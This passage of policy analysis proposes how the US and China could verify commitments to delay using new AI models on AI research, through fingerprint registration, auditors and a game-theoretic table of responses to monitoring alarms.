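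On the day training ends, the lab registers the model's fingerprint and the two governments exchange a notice, perhaps over the incident channel. When a Chinese lab later publishes its weights, anyone can compute the fingerprint and confirm that the model existed on the registered date. For closed models, an auditor has to make the comparison. The White House Accord already requires American companies to hire auditors, but Beijing is unlikely to accept their word alone, so evaluators from a third country such as Singapore might have to join them.

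Registering a model's fingerprint proves only that the model existed by that date, so a dishonest lab could use the model for a month before registering it. Evaluators inside the lab could check for this by comparing the registration with the training records and seeing which model the company's research tools run on. Without those evaluators, the rival country would mostly have to take the lab's word.

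It is a breach for the new model to write code for its successor, design experiments for it, produce its training data or grade the successor's answers. Safety research is harder to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The simplest rule is to allow only tests of the new model itself.

Accidents need separate treatment. If an engineer accidentally leaves the new model connected to a coding tool over a weekend, the rival shouldn't treat it as a breach as long as the lab reports it within three days and adds the lost time to its waiting period. This rule applies the idea of contrition from repeated games, and it gives labs a reason to admit mistakes before someone else finds them.

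**How to avoid punishing an error.** Suppose that a lab cheats in one wait out of ten, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 85 percent of those cases but also in 15 percent of honest ones. With the standard payoffs, cheating once gains 2 points and a punishment costs 3. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cheating doesn't pay as long as

2.7(d − f) ≥ 2,

where d is the chance that the rival punishes a cheat and f the chance that it punishes an honest country. The second number matters because a country that expects punishment either way might as well cheat. The rival could answer an alarm in several ways:

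| Response to an alarm | Cheats punished (d) | Honest waits punished (f) | Chance that a punished country had cheated | 2.7(d − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate at once | 85% | 15% | 39% | 1.89 |
| Retaliate only if a second, independent monitor agrees | 72% | 2% | 78% | 1.89 |
| Have an auditor examine the lab's records first | 77% | 1% | 92% | 2.05 |

The last row assumes that the auditor exposes 90 percent of cheats and clears 95 percent of honest labs. Immediate retaliation hits an innocent country about three times in five and doesn't deter cheating. Adding a second monitor spares many innocent countries but lets more cheats escape. Only the examination keeps deterrence above the threshold, but the margin is small, and it would also fall short if the monitors caught 80 percent of cheats instead of 85.

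An alarm rate of 85 percent is optimistic for violations that happen inside a building full of authorized users. Neither government has let the other's representatives into a frontier lab, and no Chinese rule yet covers models that a company uses only internally. The first commitments to wait would therefore have to be ones that each country could tolerate the other breaking.

If the auditor confirms a breach, the other country should respond in proportion: it should announce that it will skip one of its own waiting periods, do so, and then return to the agreement. Canceling the whole agreement would punish the violator more, but it would also end the inspections, which are the only way for either country to find out whether the next suspected breach is real.
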